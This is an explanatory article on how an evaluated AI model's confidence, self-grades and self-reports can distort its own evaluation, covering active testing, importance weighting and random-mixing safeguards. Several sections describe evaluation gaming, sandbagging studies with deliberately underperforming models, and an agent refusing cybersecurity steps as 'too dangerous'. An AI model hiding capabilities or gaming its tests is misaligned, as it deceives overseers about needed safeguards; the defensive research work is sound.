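# Risks of letting a model's own signals steer how it is evaluated

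## How can a model influence its own evaluation?

An evaluation of an AI model measures how well the model does a task, or how it behaves under given conditions. Evaluators rarely have time to check everything a model produces, so many use the model's own output to guide the work, such as its stated confidence, its reasoning, its account of what it did, or its grades for its own answers. Any such output that an evaluation can use is a *signal*, and the model under test is the *evaluated model*. Using signals gives the evaluated model some influence over what the evaluators find, whether or not anything in the model aims at that.

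Suppose a model gives 10,000 answers, each with a confidence level, and a team can check only 100 of them. The team checks the 100 with the lowest confidence. If the model gave 9,000 answers a confidence of 95% and the other 1,000 a confidence of 50%, all 100 checks fall in the smaller group, and about 50 of them find a mistake. The team learns nothing about the other 9,000 answers. The model made about 950 mistakes in all if 95% of those answers are right, and about 1,850 if only 85% are right, but the audit results would look the same in both cases.

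If the team reports the 50 mistakes in its 100 checks as the overall error rate, it will give a figure of 50%, when the true rate is 9.5% or 18.5%. *Active Testing* (Kossen, Farquhar and colleagues, 2021) warned of this overestimate, because the items a model is least certain about tend to be harder than average. If the team instead corrects the 50 mistakes and assumes that the confident answers are sound, it will be too optimistic. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (Choi, Kuai and colleagues, 2026) points out that an audit weighted towards low confidence can under-represent errors among confident answers.

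### Basic terms

The full set of test items, here 10,000, is the *pool*. A *label* is the correct answer or trusted verdict for one item, and it usually costs something to obtain. A *loss* is a number for how bad one answer is, given its label. The simplest loss is 0 for a right answer and 1 for a wrong one, and its average over the pool is the *error rate*. For a pool of *N* items, where the model gives the answer *f(xᵢ)* to item *xᵢ* and the label is *yᵢ*, the average loss is

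$$R = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ell\big(f(x_i),\, y_i\big)$$

Evaluators who can pay for only *M* < *N* labels have to estimate *R* from part of the sum. Berrada, Kossen and colleagues (2025) set up the problem this way in *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models*. Active testing means choosing which items to label so that fewer labels give a good estimate.

Other losses use the model's probabilities as well as its final answer. The logarithmic loss is −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the correct answer. The loss on an item is 0.69 when *p* is 50% and 4.6 when *p* is 1%. A few confident mistakes can therefore make up much of the total loss, and a search for low-confidence items misses them.

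*Calibration* is the match between stated confidence and the share of answers that are right. Of 1,000 answers given with 90% confidence, a well-calibrated model gets about 900 right. A model that gets 700 of them right is overconfident by 20 percentage points. Calibration is separate from skill, so a weak model that answers with 30% confidence and is right 30% of the time is perfectly calibrated.

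A *surrogate* is a second model that predicts, before labels are available, where the evaluated model will err. Evaluators can use it to choose items without relying on the evaluated model's confidence alone.

### Why evaluators use these signals

Labels are expensive because experts have to produce them. *Metric Match* (2026) cites a rate of up to $500 an hour for expert oncologists, on labelling tasks that sometimes take several hours. Kossen and colleagues mention scientific applications in which one label can take expert researchers weeks of laboratory work. For *GDPval* (2025), a benchmark of professional work tasks, experts in each occupation compared finished pieces of work without knowing who or what had made them, and each comparison took over an hour on average. An automated grader agreed with the experts 66% of the time, close to the 71% rate at which the experts agreed with one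 another.

Human reference runs cost even more than human grades. *TasteVal* (2026), which compares AI systems with human experts on machine-learning experiments, reports that an expert's run cost $9,123 on average, including salary and computing time. A run by the best-performing model cost $282.

The other pressure is the volume of transcripts. Pilditch, Voudouris and colleagues (2026), in *Transect*, examined one evaluation in which an AI agent, a model that plans and uses tools over many steps, had to produce a machine-learning paper from a research brief. The run generated almost 13 million tokens, the word fragments in which language models read and write, and 89% of them came from sub-agents that the main agent had delegated work to. Pilditch and colleagues call the result a "human attention bottleneck", because reviewers' time cannot grow as fast as the transcripts. Dubois, Zorer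 and colleagues (2026), in *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems*, accept that nobody can read every transcript in a large set. They advise evaluators to sample transcripts and to use language models as scanners that pick out some for closer reading. They also suggest asking the scanner for its confidence, to find cases that are hard to classify.

In one example from mathematics, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an internal model in a single day in October 2026. According to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026), a sign error in one manuscript also invalidated a construction that two others relied on, and the company withdrew all three. That small share reflects only the faults that someone had found within a day.

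Berrada and colleagues note that new models arrive in quick succession and that test data can leak into training, so evaluators must repeatedly collect new test items and pay to label them.

### Selection, weighting and grading

A signal can enter an evaluation at three decisions: which items to test, how much each result counts, and whether an answer is good.

*Selection* is the decision in the opening case. The usual signals are probabilities and stated confidence, though a model's self-reports can also direct evaluators to some episodes and away from others. *Reliable AI-Assisted Decisions via Selective Auditing* (2026) gives an example from data labelling. GPT-4o proposes a label for each data point and a probability that the label is right, which helps to decide whether a human looks at the data point. If no human does, the model's label stands. The method does not assume that the probabilities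 are calibrated, and its error rates generally stayed close to their targets. A poor signal can therefore be useful for selection if the procedure around it allows for its faults.

A model's answers can also affect which questions count as hard. *FinExam-10K* (2026), a benchmark of about 10,200 financial questions, sorts them into easy, medium and hard based on the results of 17 models. If a model's own results counted, each question it got wrong would be more likely to be rated hard, so its failures would collect in the hard group and its score on easy questions would be inflated. To avoid this, *FinExam-10K* groups the questions separately for each model, using only the results of the other 16.

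*Weighting* determines how much a result contributes to the final score. A model's stated confidence can serve as the weight, as in *VB* (2026), which tests whether models can judge what is visible in an image. A correct answer scores the confidence the model stated, so a correct answer at 85% scores 0.85. A wrong answer scores zero at any confidence, and declining to answer earns a fixed partial credit. This rule prevents a model from scoring well on wrong answers by giving them with low confidence, but a model can still raise its expected score by overstating its confidence. If it has probability *p* of being right and states confidence *c*, its expected score is *p* × *c*, which is highest at *c* = 1 whatever *p* is. If two models each get 80 of 100 answers right, one that always claims certainty would score 80 points, while one that always claims 60% confidence would score 48.

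When evaluators are more likely to pick some test items than others, they can correct their estimate with *importance weights*, which count a result more heavily the less likely its item was to be chosen. If the evaluated model's confidence determined those probabilities, it also indirectly determines the weights.

*Grading* means judging an answer. A model can influence it through its own grades, its explanations of its answers and its reports of its conduct. *The Granularity Gap* (2026), a study of sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear, used a Gemini model to judge answers from the Gemini family, including its own. Across 8,830 responses, the judge rated its own generation of models as slightly more sycophantic than the others, and it was stricter than an outside judge, DeepSeek V3. A judge with a conflict of interest therefore does not always err in its own favor.

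The effects of these decisions compound. In the version of the opening case with 1,850 mistakes, the model gave 1,350 of them 95% confidence. A random sample of 100 answers would contain 13 or 14 of those confident mistakes on average. If the model then graded the sample and passed half of them, the team would see about seven. If the team instead sampled only the least confident answers, the sample would contain none of them, whoever graded it.

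### Miscalibration, bias and strategy

A team that finally gets labels for its confident answers, and finds many of them wrong, still has to work out why.

The simplest explanation is *honest miscalibration*, in which the model's confidence is simply a poor estimate of its accuracy. This is common. Choi and colleagues tested eight models on 1,000 exam-style questions with images and found all of them overconfident on average. Even Claude Sonnet 5's stated confidence was 10.1 points above its accuracy, and the widest gap was 59.6 points. Some models do much better on other material. *Evaluating Decision Models for Text Annotation in Computational Social Science* (2026) compared a specialised labelling model, which gives a probability for every possible label, with 19 other models that stated their confidence in words. The specialised model was better calibrated than 16 of them, but three frontier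 models from a single vendor were better calibrated still. Evaluators therefore have to measure calibration for each model and task.

*Bias without intent* is a lean in a particular direction, such as self-preference, a model's tendency to overrate its own output. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) found self-preference in medical question answering, where every judge ranked its own answer more favourably than outside judges did. But uncertainty can look like self-preference, because a judge that fails on a hard question is likely to misjudge answers to that question, including its own. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) separated the two by replacing the judge's own wrong answer with another model's wrong answer, so that self-preference could not affect the result. In reruns of four well-known self-preference studies, the judges' uncertainty accounted for 89.6% of the measured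 effect on average. Some bias remained, but it was much smaller than the raw measurements.

*Strategic behaviour* differs from both because the model's output depends on the consequences of the evaluation result. *Emergent Strategic Reasoning Risks in AI* (2026) describes "evaluation gaming" as a model manipulating its performance to influence deployment decisions, safety assessments or capability ratings. The warning signs it lists include correct reasoning followed by a deliberately wrong answer, and uneven results on tasks of equal difficulty. Uneven results are weak evidence, since models with no strategy also produce them.

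Deliberate underperformance is hard to distinguish from inability, even for people who are looking for it. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which one team prepared five models, two of them trained to underperform on certain tests, and a second team tried to identify those two. The second team had 160 person-hours and was not allowed to retrain the models. It classified only one of the five correctly, missing one underperformer and accusing all three harmless models. Because the first team had trained the models to underperform, the experiment tested detection and could not show anything about motive. *Sandbagging in a Simple Survival Bandit Problem* (2025) takes a theoretical approach, with a statistical test meant to distinguish deliberate underperformance from incompetence using only a sequence of test scores.

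The right correction depends on the cause of the bias. If a model is consistently overconfident by ten points, evaluators can measure the gap with a small labelled sample and adjust for it. If the model favours its own work, an outside judge that does not share this bias can reveal it. A strategic model might behave well only on the items it recognises as checks, in which case a correction based on those items would fail on all others.

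### Hidden weakness and hidden strength

A misleading signal can make a model look better or safer than it is. The unchecked confident mistakes in the opening case are an example of such a *hidden weakness*, as is a fault that the model leaves out of its report. A signal can also make a model look less capable than it is. This *hidden strength* is a concern because developers use tests of dangerous capabilities to decide which safeguards a model needs. Taylor and colleagues warn that a model that conceals its capabilities, a practice called *sandbagging*, could be deployed with too few safeguards.

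A model can have hidden abilities without scheming to hide them. Taylor and colleagues note that developers could cause this by mistake, for example through a shallow attempt to make a model unlearn dangerous knowledge, and that a malicious developer could train it in on purpose. Refusals can also lower a model's score. Dubois and colleagues investigated unexpectedly low results on a set of cybersecurity challenges and found that the agent had sometimes declined key steps, often describing them as "too dangerous". Someone who saw only the scores would have mistaken those refusals for a lack of skill. An underconfident model would also appear less capable than it is on a test like *VB*, because it would decline questions that it could have answered.

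Labelling more answers helps with only one of these problems. A team that labelled all 10,000 answers would know the exact error rate, even if the model was confident in its wrong answers. But the team still would not know whether the model could have done better, because deliberate and honest mistakes get the same label. Taylor and colleagues could tell in their experiment because, unlike an ordinary model, each underperforming model had a password that restored its ability. With the password, the model had to score at least ten percentage points higher on at least one task.

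## What happens when the model's confidence picks the test questions?

In active testing, evaluators sample test items at random rather than checking only the least confident answers. They give items the model probably got wrong a higher chance of selection, then correct the result for those unequal chances. Averaged over many repetitions, the corrected figure equals the true error rate, however poorly the model's confidence predicts its mistakes. But evaluators usually run an evaluation once, and confident mistakes can have such a low chance of selection that a single run almost never includes one.

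### How active testing works

Kossen and colleagues start with a fixed model and a pool of *N* unlabelled items, and proceed as follows:

1. A surrogate assigns a probability to every possible label of every item.
2. From those probabilities, the evaluators compute the loss they should expect from the evaluated model's answer to each item.
3. They divide each expected loss by the total. This gives the *acquisition distribution* *q*, where *q(i)* is the chance that item *i* comes next.
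4. They draw one item according to *q*, pay for its label, and record the loss and the chance the item had.
5. They take the item out of the pool, retrain the surrogate if they can afford to, and repeat until they have *M* labels.

If the evaluated model serves as its own surrogate, its confidence determines which test questions are chosen. With the logarithmic loss, the expected loss is then the *entropy* of the model's probabilities, which is high when they spread over many labels and close to zero when one label has nearly all the probability. Kossen and colleagues point out the drawback that such a surrogate's predictions can never differ from those of the model under test.

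The draws favour items with high expected loss, so a plain average of the results would be too high. The correction is the *levelled unbiased risk estimator*, or LURE, from Farquhar, Gal and Rainforth (2021), in *On Statistical Bias In Active Learning*:

$$\hat R = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} v_m\,\ell_{i_m}, \qquad v_m = 1 + \left(\frac{u_m}{q(i_m)} - 1\right)\frac{N-M}{N-m}$$

The *m*-th draw produces item *iₘ* with loss ℓ and importance weight *vₘ*. Just before that draw, *N* − *m* + 1 items remain, and each would have a chance of *uₘ* = 1/(*N* − *m* + 1) in a random draw. If *q* gives every item that same chance, the bracket is zero, every weight is 1, and LURE is the ordinary average. Suppose the evaluators want 100 labels from a pool of 10,000. The first item drawn has a weight of 0.34 if *q* gave it three times the ordinary chance, and 99 if *q* gave it a hundredth of that chance.

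To see why LURE is unbiased, meaning that its average over many repetitions is the true loss *R*, suppose that the evaluators have already labelled *m* − 1 items and are about to draw the next. Consider the quantity

$$a_m = \frac{\ell_{i_m}}{N\,q(i_m)} + \frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{m-1}\ell_{i_t}$$

The expected value of the first term is the sum, over all remaining items, of each item's chance *q(i)* of being drawn times its value ℓᵢ/(*N q(i)*). The *q*'s cancel, leaving the total loss of the unlabelled items divided by *N*. The second term adds the losses the evaluators already know, bringing the total to *R*. This holds at every step, regardless of the earlier draws, so any weighted average of the *aₘ* with fixed coefficients also has the expected value *R*. LURE is one such average, with coefficients that give every draw an expected weight of 1 so that early draws do not count for more than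 late ones.

The proof requires only that *q* give every remaining item a nonzero probability of being picked. Farquhar and colleagues also show that if the sampler can never pick certain items, the estimate falls short, on average, by the total loss of those items divided by *N*. The surrogate's predictions can be completely wrong without biasing the estimate, but they affect how far a single run's estimate is from the true value.

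### The best odds for each item

The best *q* is easier to find if the evaluators put each item back after drawing it, which changes little when the sample is small and the pool is large. Each draw then contributes ℓᵢ/(*N qᵢ*), and the variance of the average over *M* draws is

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat R) = \frac{1}{M}\left(\frac{1}{N^2}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{\mathbb{E}[\ell_i^2]}{q_i} - R^2\right)$$

Only the sum depends on *q*. The chances must add up to 1, so raising one means lowering another. Moving a little probability from item *j* to item *i* reduces the sum whenever 𝔼[ℓᵢ²]/*qᵢ*² is larger than the same ratio for *j*. At the minimum, that ratio is the same for all items, so *qᵢ* is proportional to √𝔼[ℓᵢ²].

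If the evaluators knew every loss in advance, this rule would make *qᵢ* proportional to the loss. Every draw would then give exactly *R*, so one label would be enough. Kossen and colleagues confirmed this in a simulation that used the true losses for sampling.

In practice evaluators have only probabilities. When a wrong answer has a loss of 1 and a right one 0, the expected squared loss is the probability of error, *pᵢ*, so the best *qᵢ* is proportional to √*pᵢ*. Evaluators should therefore draw an item with a 36% chance of error six times as often as an item with a 1% chance. Drawing in proportion to *pᵢ* would make it 36 times as often. That is no better than choosing uniformly at random, because *qᵢ* = *pᵢ*/(*NR*) and *qᵢ* = 1/*N* both make the sum equal to *N*²*R*. Drawing in proportion to *pᵢ* uses so many labels on doubtful items that the few mistakes among the others carry very large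 weights, which exactly cancels the gain.

The square root also appears in related work. *Active Statistical Inference* (Zrnic and Candès, 2024) derives it for estimates that combine a model's predictions with a limited number of human labels. *Sample Efficient Model Evaluation* (Yilmaz, Hayes and colleagues, 2021) minimises a sum of the same form to estimate accuracy and related scores. Kossen and colleagues had used the expected loss itself, which for accuracy is the error probability without the root. *Prediction-Powered Active Testing* (Ashouritaklimi, Kilian and colleagues, 2026) uses the root of the expected squared loss instead.

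### When classifiers chose their own test items

Kossen and colleagues compared several surrogates in 2021, all on image classifiers that are tiny by current standards. In one experiment, they trained a ResNet-18, a standard image network, on only 250 pictures of clothing from the Fashion-MNIST dataset. They then estimated its logarithmic loss on a pool of 5,000 pictures, using up to 1,000 labels, and repeated the procedure 872 times. Choosing items by the network's own entropy gave larger errors than choosing at random, even though the team kept each item's chance of being picked to at least a fifth of what it would be in a random draw.

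In a second experiment, Kossen and colleagues compared the expected loss of each item with its true loss for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. The entropy underestimated the loss on some items by orders of magnitude. For example, if a model answers a yes-or-no question and gives the right answer a probability of one in a million, the entropy of its two probabilities is about 0.000015, but the true loss is 13.8, nearly a million times larger. A floor limits the weight on such an item to about 5, but a rare loss of 13.8 counted five times still distorts the estimate.

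The model's own confidence was sometimes a good guide. Kossen and colleagues also tested a Bayesian neural network, which is built to represent its own uncertainty, on handwritten digits. Choosing test images by the network's entropy beat choosing at random even after training on 250 images, and it saved many labels after training on 50,000, when the network was well calibrated. Evaluators rarely know in advance whether a model is well calibrated, since measuring calibration takes labels too. Kossen and colleagues call relying on the original model a "last resort", for use only when there is significant reason to trust its uncertainties.

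Separate surrogates did better. A random forest, a much simpler kind of model, was the best surrogate for the Fashion-MNIST network because it made different mistakes, although it was not clearly more accurate than the network. On CIFAR-100, a group of separately trained networks avoided most of the severe underestimates. With such groups as surrogates and full-sized training sets, active testing needed about a quarter as many labels as random choice on the simpler datasets, and about half as many on CIFAR-100. Berrada and colleagues also use separate surrogates to test language models.

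The problem was already visible in earlier work. Sawade, Landwehr and colleagues (2010), in *Active Risk Estimation*, let a classifier's own probabilities set the odds. For a right-or-wrong loss, their rule is

$$q_i \propto \sqrt{(1-2R_\theta)\,p_i + R_\theta^2}$$

where *pᵢ* is the model's stated chance of error on item *i*, and *R*_θ, the "introspective risk", is the average of those stated chances over the pool. The extra terms appear because their estimator divides by the sum of the weights. The rule worked well for a reasonably calibrated spam filter that they tested on newer email than it had trained on. About 70 labels chosen this way were as informative as 200 random ones. Then Sawade and colleagues tried naive Bayes, a simple classifier known for extreme probabilities. It misclassified several items with extreme confidence, the sampler rarely selected those items, and random choice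 gave the better estimate.

Language models that state their confidence in words can cause the same problem. In *Robust Sampling for Active Statistical Inference*, Li, Zrnic and Candès (2025) used GPT-4o's labels and confidence scores on three sets of texts to estimate quantities such as the share of news headlines that contain misinformation. Their estimate takes the model's label for every text and adds a correction from the texts that humans also labelled. That correction estimates the model's average error, so the same arithmetic applies. When Li and colleagues drew texts for human labelling in proportion to one minus the stated confidence, overconfident scores made some texts very unlikely to be drawn, and the resulting intervals were often wide. In a separate test on survey data, they deliberately trained a small predictor on too little data. Sampling by its uncertainty then gave less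 precise results than random sampling with the same number of labels.

### Two hundred confident mistakes

Suppose the evaluated model answers a pool of 10,000 yes-or-no questions and gives a 36% chance of error for 2,000 of its answers and a 1% chance for the other 8,000. If these estimates are accurate, the model makes 720 mistakes in the low-confidence group and 80 in the high-confidence group, for an overall error rate of 8%.

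The square roots of 36% and 1% are 0.6 and 0.1. Over the whole pool they add up to 2,000, so each doubtful item has a chance of 0.6/2,000, or 0.03%, at each draw, and each sure item a chance of 0.005%. About 60% of the labels go to the doubtful group. With replacement, the weight is 1/(*N q*), which is ⅓ for a doubtful item and 2 for a sure one. The variance formula gives

$$\frac{1}{10{,}000^2}\left(\frac{720}{0.0003}+\frac{80}{0.00005}\right) - 0.08^2 = 0.04 - 0.0064 = 0.0336$$

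for a single draw. Dividing by 100 and taking the root gives a standard error of 1.8 percentage points for 100 labels. Random choice gives 2.7 points, and so does drawing in proportion to the stated error without the root. Adding the floor of Kossen and colleagues to that last rule would bring it down to 2.3 points, because the floor shifts some labels back to the sure items. This may be part of the reason why their accuracy estimates improved on random choice even without the square root.

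Honest confidence is therefore worth having. In this pool, 100 labels chosen by the square-root rule are as informative as about 219 random ones.

Suppose instead that the model gets 200 of the sure items wrong, and on each it states an error chance of one in a million. The pool then contains 720 + 78 + 200 = 998 mistakes, so the true error rate is 9.98%. The table compares the odds and weights under the square-root rule with those from a mixture in which the evaluators draw half of the items at random.

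| Group | Items | Stated error | True error | Share of draws, confidence only | Weight, confidence only | Share of draws, half random | Weight, half random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doubtful | 2,000 | 36% | 36% | 60.6% | 0.33 | 40.3% | 0.50 |
| Sure, and usually right | 7,800 | 1% | 1% | 39.4% | 1.98 | 58.7% | 1.33 |
| Sure, and always wrong | 200 | 0.0001% | 100% | 0.01% | 198 | 1.0% | 1.99 |

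When the model's confidence alone sets the odds of drawing each item, only about one draw in 10,000 comes from the hidden group. About 99% of evaluations with 100 labels and about 90% of those with 1,000 labels never draw an item from it. In the 1,000-label evaluations that miss the group, the estimated error rate is about 8.0%, with a standard error of 0.6 points. The usual 95% interval, about 6.9% to 9.1%, excludes the true rate. The team would need almost 30,000 draws, three times the size of the pool, to have a 95% chance of drawing even one hidden item.

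LURE's guarantee still holds, but only for the average over all possible runs. In a 100-label run, a single hidden item adds 198/100 = 1.98 to the estimate, or 198 percentage points. Of every hundred such runs, about 99 give roughly 8% and one gives roughly 206%, an impossible error rate. These average 9.98%, as the proof requires. With 1,000 labels, each hidden item adds 19.8 points. Most runs give about 8%, nearly all of the rest give about 28%, and hardly any land near the truth. If a team that got 28% capped the large weight at 2, its result would look normal again, but only because the cap removed almost all of the hidden group's contribution.

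The true standard error of the 1,000-label estimate is 6.3 points, about eleven times the reported 0.6, and almost all of it comes from the hidden items. The team calculates its standard error from the items it drew, so a group it never drew adds nothing to it. Sawade and colleagues observed an extreme form of this in their experiments. Small samples sometimes contained no mistakes, so the estimated variance was zero and the confidence interval shrank to a single point.

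Each hidden item has a one in two million chance of being picked at each draw, which in practice is almost the same as no chance. If the chance were exactly zero, the formula of Farquhar and colleagues would give a bias of 200/10,000, or 2 points. With the tiny chance, the estimator is formally unbiased, but 90% of the 1,000-label runs give the same result as they would with the biased estimator.

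The damage is greater for a loss that penalizes confident mistakes. With the logarithmic loss, each hidden item adds 13.8 to the total, and the 200 of them account for about 61% of it. A sample that misses them would give an average loss of about 0.17 instead of the true 0.45. These numbers are the same whether the 200 statements are honest misjudgements or deliberate distortions.

### Drawing a share of the items at random

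The standard safeguard is to let chance alone decide some of the draws. With a random share *e*, the odds become

$$q_{\text{mix}}(i) = (1-e)\,q(i) + \frac{e}{N}$$

so every item keeps at least *e* times the chance that it would have in a fully random draw, and no weight can exceed 1/*e*. The idea comes from general statistics. Hesterberg (1995), in *Weighted Average Importance Sampling and Defensive Mixture Distributions*, showed that mixing the original distribution into the sampling distribution bounds the weights. Farquhar and colleagues suggest a version for selection rules with no randomness of their own, such as always taking the least confident item: with a small probability, the evaluators ignore the rule and pick uniformly.

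With *e* = ½, weights in the example are at most 2, and the hidden group receives about 1% of the draws. A sample of 1,000 labels includes about ten items from the group on average and misses it entirely about once in 24,000 runs. The estimate centres on 9.98%, with a standard error of 0.9 points. With only 100 labels, about 36% of runs still miss the group, but each item drawn from it adds 2 points to the estimate instead of 198.

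If the model's statements are all true, the half-random draw has only a slightly larger standard error than the confidence-based draw: 2.0 points for 100 labels, compared with 1.8. Random choice has a standard error of 2.7. The increase is limited in any half-and-half mixture, because every item keeps at least half of its chance of being picked under each method. The sum in the variance formula can therefore be at most twice as large as under the better of the two.

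A simple rule gives the number of labels. Suppose that a hidden group makes up a share *h* of the pool and that the model's confidence gives it practically no chance. Each draw then hits the group with a probability of about *eh*, and the probability that *n* draws all miss it is about exp(−*ehn*). For a 95% chance of at least one hit, this has to fall to 5%, so

$$n \approx \frac{\ln 20}{e\,h} \approx \frac{3}{e\,h}$$

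The hidden group in the example (*h* = 2%) requires about 300 labels if half are chosen at random, and about 1,500 if a tenth are. A group ten times smaller requires about 3,000 labels with half chosen at random. One hit proves that such mistakes exist but gives little information about how common they are. Even with the ten or so hits in a 1,000-label run, the estimate of the group's size has a standard error of about a third of its value.

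A random share that is large enough for the proofs can therefore be much too small to find anything. Any positive share makes LURE unbiased. The floor of Kossen and colleagues works much like a random share of 0.2, which would need around 750 labels to find the group in the example. Ashouritaklimi and colleagues mix in a small uniform share, and their mathematics shows how its size matters. If every remaining item has a chance of at least β/*N*, the variance of LURE satisfies

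$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat R) \le \frac{1}{\beta M}\cdot\frac{N}{N-M+1}\cdot\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ell_i^2$$

A random share of *e* guarantees that β is at least *e*. For 1,000 labels in the example, *e* = ½ keeps the standard error below 1.5 points, however misleading the model's confidence is. With confidence alone, β is about 0.005, and the bound rises to about 15 points. Ashouritaklimi and colleagues prove that their confidence intervals reach the intended coverage as the sample grows, if β stays above some fixed positive value. But a model that is certain enough of its mistakes can make β so small that this condition is technically met yet offers no protection at any practical sample size.

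Evaluators can also analyse the random draws separately. Of 500 purely random items from the example, about 400 would have a stated error of 1% or less. The model's statements imply about four mistakes among these 400, but evaluators would find about 14. That is far more than chance would explain, and it shows that the model is overconfident on the very items that the other draws rarely include. Evaluators can also calculate a plain error rate from the 500 items without importance weights, with a standard error of 1.3 points.

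### How large should the random share be?

Zrnic and Candès recommend mixing some uniform random sampling into the selection rule because a model's estimated uncertainty may be close to zero where its error is large. They tune the share of random sampling on past data when they have some, and use one half by default when items arrive one at a time. Sfyraki and Wang (2026), in *Revisiting Active Sequential Prediction-Powered Mean Estimation*, tested that default by rerunning the published code on the same survey data with different shares. Fully random sampling gave slightly narrower intervals than the half-and-half mixture. On two other real datasets and a synthetic one, fully random sampling was comparable and often better.

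Sfyraki and Wang's analysis suggests that poor uncertainty estimates, though the natural explanation, may not fully explain the results. They studied a procedure that learns from past items how often to ask for labels, without looking at the current item. Its labelling probability rises to the maximum the budget allows, which is the same as labelling at a constant rate. In all of these experiments, the estimates still used the model's predictions for the unlabelled items. The results are therefore evidence against using confidence to choose what to label, but leave open whether a model's predictions are useful in other ways.

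Li and colleagues use the data to decide how to mix uniform and confidence-based sampling. They label every item in an initial batch and use the results to predict the size of the model's errors. They then pick the mix that should give the lowest variance, allowing for mistakes in that prediction. In large samples, the best mix is never worse than either method alone. On the GPT-4o texts, the procedure was essentially never worse than either method and sometimes much better than both.

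However, they recommend a geometric blend, which multiplies powers of the two probabilities, whereas the mixture above adds the probabilities. The geometric blend performed best in their tests, but it protects less against extreme confidence because a tiny probability keeps the product small. At an even blend, the hidden group in the example would receive only 0.16% of the draws, and about a fifth of 1,000-label runs would miss it, compared with almost none under the additive mixture.

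Evaluators can also limit how much extreme confidence counts. Yilmaz and colleagues warn that using a model's probabilities unchanged "places great faith in the model". For yes-or-no classifiers, they move each probability a tenth of the way towards 50%. A stated error of one in a million then becomes 5%, and a stated error of 1% becomes 5.9%, so the sampler draws the two items at nearly the same rate. With the square-root rule, the hidden group in the example would receive about 1.4% of the draws, and the standard error for 100 labels in the honest case would be 2.0 points. These results are as good as those from drawing half of the items at random.

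An older method, which Kossen and colleagues contrast with their own, sorts the pool into bands by confidence and samples at random within each band. If the evaluators put all 8,000 sure items in one band and give it 40 of every 100 labels, one label in 100 falls on the hidden group, and the standard error in the honest case stays at 1.8 points. This works because, within the band, an item is equally likely to be checked whether the model puts its chance of error at one in a hundred or one in a million. The protection would disappear if the evaluators made a separate band for the most extreme claims and gave it few labels.

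The rule of Sawade and colleagues has a built-in safeguard: an item with a stated error of zero still has a chance of being drawn proportional to *R*_θ. In the example, the rule would send about 0.8% of the draws to the hidden group. But the strength of this safeguard depends on the model, because *R*_θ is the average of the model's own stated errors. At an average of 8%, no item's chance can fall below about 29% of its chance in a random draw. At an average of 0.01%, the guaranteed minimum is only 1%. The protection is therefore weakest for models with the lowest average stated error. If evaluators instead fix in advance a share of the draws to be made at random, that protection does not depend on anything the model states.

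Even if a large share of the labels is random, the evaluators can miss small groups. With 1,000 labels, half of them random, a group has to make up about 0.6% of the pool for the evaluators to have a 95% chance of drawing at least one of its items. Missing a smaller group changes the error rate by at most 0.6 points, which may be acceptable. But with the logarithmic loss, 60 items with a loss of 13.8 each would raise the average loss in the honest version of the example by almost half.

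## Does it help if a different model picks the questions?

A second model helps if it is competent at the task and makes different mistakes from the evaluated model. In the earlier example, the evaluated model assigns a one-in-a-million chance of error to each of the 200 hidden items, so the expected logarithmic loss under its own probabilities is near zero. If a surrogate gives the other answer a 30% chance, the expected loss rises to about 4.1. That is six times the expected loss for an answer that both models give a 36% chance of being wrong, so the sampler will pick the hidden item often. If the surrogate gives the same wrong answer the same near-certain probability, the expected loss stays near zero and the item stays hidden.

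### A cheaper model as the guide

Earlier active-testing methods retrained the surrogate as labels came in, which is expensive for a language model. Berrada and colleagues instead put a few labelled examples in the surrogate's prompt, 50 for most tasks, and then left it unchanged. This technique is called *in-context learning*. The surrogate processes each item in the pool once, and the evaluators compute a score for item *x*:

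$$a(x) = -\sum_y \pi(y\mid x)\,\ln f(y\mid x)$$

Here π is the surrogate's probability for label *y*, and *f* is the evaluated model's. The score is the cross-entropy, which is the evaluated model's expected logarithmic loss if the surrogate's probabilities are right. It is large when the surrogate assigns a substantial probability to a label that has a probability near zero under the evaluated model.

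Berrada and colleagues tested Llama 2 models with 7 billion and 70 billion parameters on four text-classification tasks, including film-review sentiment and hate speech. When a model guided the choice of questions, the squared error of the estimated loss was a median of 32% lower than with random choice, across tasks, models and budgets of up to 400 labels. Random choice would need about 47% more labels to do as well, because its squared error shrinks roughly in proportion to the number of labels. The 7B model worked well for choosing questions to test the 70B model. Gemma 3 4B, a small model from a different developer, also worked.

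The cross-entropy still depends partly on the evaluated model's probabilities. Berrada and colleagues therefore tried choosing items by the surrogate's entropy alone, and found this "surprisingly effective" when they used the 7B model to choose test items for the 70B model. Evaluators can then pick the items before the evaluated model has answered anything, so its signals don't influence the selection.

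A surrogate that picks questions independently of the evaluated model can miss that model's confident mistakes. Suppose the surrogate is 99% sure of the right answer to a yes-or-no question, and the evaluated model gives that answer a one-in-a-million chance. The cross-entropy is 13.7 nats, but the surrogate's entropy is only 0.056. Evaluators who use the entropy alone will rarely check this question, although comparing the two models' predictions would have exposed the mistake.

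The surrogate also has to be good enough. On MMLU, a set of four-option questions from 57 subjects, Gemma 3 1B scored about 25%, no better than guessing, and choosing items with it brought no benefit. With 100 labels for the 70B model, choosing items with Gemma 3 4B cut the squared error by 17% compared with random choice. Using the 7B Llama raised the error by 23%, and using the 70B model as its own surrogate raised it by 10%. Gemma 3 4B answered fewer of these questions correctly than the 70B model (58% against 65%), so its advantage probably came from making different mistakes. With 400 labels, the advantage disappeared.

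Berrada and colleagues also estimated the likely size of a single run's error by resampling the run's weighted losses many times and measuring how much the average varied. Their approximate 95% intervals for the mean squared error contained the true value 88% of the time, and about 94% in most settings with at least 100 labels. However, like the standard errors in the earlier example, these intervals do not reveal a hidden group.

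### When the labels were wrong

In one test, on film-review sentiment, the estimate for the 70B model had 3.4 times the squared error of random choice after 400 labels when the surrogate was the same model with the same examples in its prompt. Berrada and colleagues traced the failure to the dataset. The model had a loss above 5 on 45 of the 10,000 sentences, and 75% of those had wrong labels. When they removed the 136 sentences with a loss above 3, 67% of which had wrong labels, the problem disappeared.

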